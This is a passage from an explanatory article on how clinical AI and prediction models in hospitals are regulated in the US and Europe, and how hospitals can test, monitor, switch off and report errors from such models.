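The four conditions depend on what software does, not who wrote it. In practice, the FDA concentrates on companies that sell devices, so a hospital that uses its own score only on its own patients is unlikely to face a review. European law has a formal exemption for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself. The hospital must meet basic safety requirements, show that no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, and not transfer the device to another organisation. NYU could not use this exemption to supply NYUTron to other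 hospitals.

**An insurance-denial predictor** is the easiest case in the United States, where software for a hospital's administrative support is not a device, so it doesn't have to meet the four conditions. The European device rules don't cover it either, because it has no medical purpose. But if a public hospital used it to decide which patients to accept, it might fall under the AI Act's rules on access to essential services.

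Administrative software can still affect care. Nonalgorithmic describes WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the figure to 84%. The clinicians reversed about 58% of the AI's refusals (22 ÷ 38). Without their review, software that no device regulator had checked might have kept those patients from getting treatment.

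Epic's Curiosity model can estimate the chance of hundreds of events, and its legal status in the United States depends on which event it is used to predict.

| Question put to the same model | Likely position under the FDA's guidance |
|---|---|
| How many beds will the ward need on Friday? | Administrative, so not a device |
| Will this patient have a heart attack in the next few years? | Device rules probably not enforced, if a doctor can review the basis |
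| Will this patient have a heart attack in the next 24 hours? | Regulated device |

The model's inputs also raise a difficulty, because a patient's timeline can contain both data that the FDA accepts and data that breaks its inputs condition. The FDA accepts daily results from a routine blood panel, but it counts a series of results over 24 hours from troponin tests, which check for heart damage, as a pattern, and that breaks the condition.

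A regulator also needs to know a model's purpose before deciding what evidence to ask for. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended use, the users, the patients and the results of validation. Epic's researchers tested Comet on 78 tasks, but users could ask it to do others that weren't tested.

The practical solution is to approve particular uses. The FDA already has a policy for products with several functions that lets it assess the regulated ones separately. Epic's plan to evaluate Curiosity case by case would fit this approach. But the software would then have to block unapproved questions, and a general model is appealing largely because it can answer new ones. A chart assistant that accepts any typed question poses the same problem.

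### What a hospital can check itself

A hospital should first test a model on its own recent records, leaving out anything staff entered too late to be used in the prediction, and then run it on new patients with the scores hidden from staff. This silent run also shows how many alerts staff would receive, so the hospital can choose a threshold its nurses can handle before anyone acts on a score.

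After launch, the hospital needs to compare predicted and observed outcomes. Suppose a model predicts that 12% of discharged patients will return, but the true rate rises to 15%. The table shows how likely two invented hospitals are to notice the increase within a month. The normal range covers the results that chance alone would produce in about 95% of months.

| | Large hospital | Small hospital |
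|---|---|---|
| Discharges per month | 1,000 | 100 |
| Expected returns | 120 | 12 |
| Normal range | 100 to 140 | 6 to 18 |
| Chance of a month above the range at 15% | About 80% | About 16% |

The small hospital can pool data from several months, but it needs ten months to collect as much evidence as the large hospital collects in one. Subgroups cause the same problem in hospitals of any size. If a tenth of the large hospital's patients belong to one ethnic group, errors in that group are as hard to detect as errors across the whole small hospital.

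Successful phone calls also lower the observed rate, so the hospital has to record which patients got a call. It could also hide the scores for a small random group of patients and check the model's calibration in that group.

Before launch, the hospital should decide what would make it switch the model off, who can do so and what staff will use instead. One month outside the normal range is weak evidence, since chance alone produces one about every 20 months. Two such months in a row, both in the same direction, would justify a pause, as would a serious injury linked to the model or a failure in the data it receives. A new version from the vendor should go back to silent running, because the earlier results came from a different model.

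### Reporting harm

Monitoring average performance won't catch every harmful error, so staff also need somewhere to report individual cases. In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, extended its problem reporting network to AI errors, including those staff caught before they reached a patient. The service is free and confidential. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they can warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

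ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9%, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Another 35% didn't know whether they had seen a wrong output, which may be the most important result because people can't report errors they don't recognise.

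Voluntary reports are useful for finding new kinds of failure, but they can't show how often AI makes mistakes. Ten reports about one tool and two about another may only mean that more hospitals use the first, or that its users are more willing to report. Reports that leave out the model's version are also hard to investigate, because the vendor may have replaced that version since the incident.

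The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has issued similar guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends confidential reporting to federally listed patient safety organisations, according to *Part 6 of the “Preparing for Joint Commission AI Certification” series*. The law protects these reports, which should make hospitals less afraid of being sued over what they disclose. But the protection also means that other hospitals may learn of a problem only if the patient safety organisation publishes a warning.

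### Is local checking enough?

The case for local checking is that a central regulator can't see how a model behaves on a particular ward. The Epic Sepsis Model did much worse at Michigan than its developer had reported, and ClinicLLM's accuracy fell sharply at one of NYU's four hospitals. Approval before sale would not have revealed the later decline there, which involved new patients and could be found only by people with access to the hospital's current records.

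But many hospitals have no data scientists, and the table above shows that even a well-staffed small hospital may have too few patients to detect a problem quickly. It also makes little sense for hundreds of hospitals to each investigate whether a vendor's training data contained leaked outcomes, when the vendor could answer once for all of them, but a small hospital has little power to insist on an answer in its contract.

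Both objections support dividing the work between vendors and hospitals. Vendors should have to disclose information only they have, such as the training data and the changes in each version, while hospitals should measure what can only be observed on site. Small hospitals that use the same version of a model could pool their monthly results, with a larger hospital or the vendor doing the analysis. Pooling would reveal a fault common to all of them much sooner, although a problem confined to one small hospital would still take months to show up. The American rule change makes this division harder because it removes the disclosure requirement for vendors just as hospitals are taking on more of the checking.
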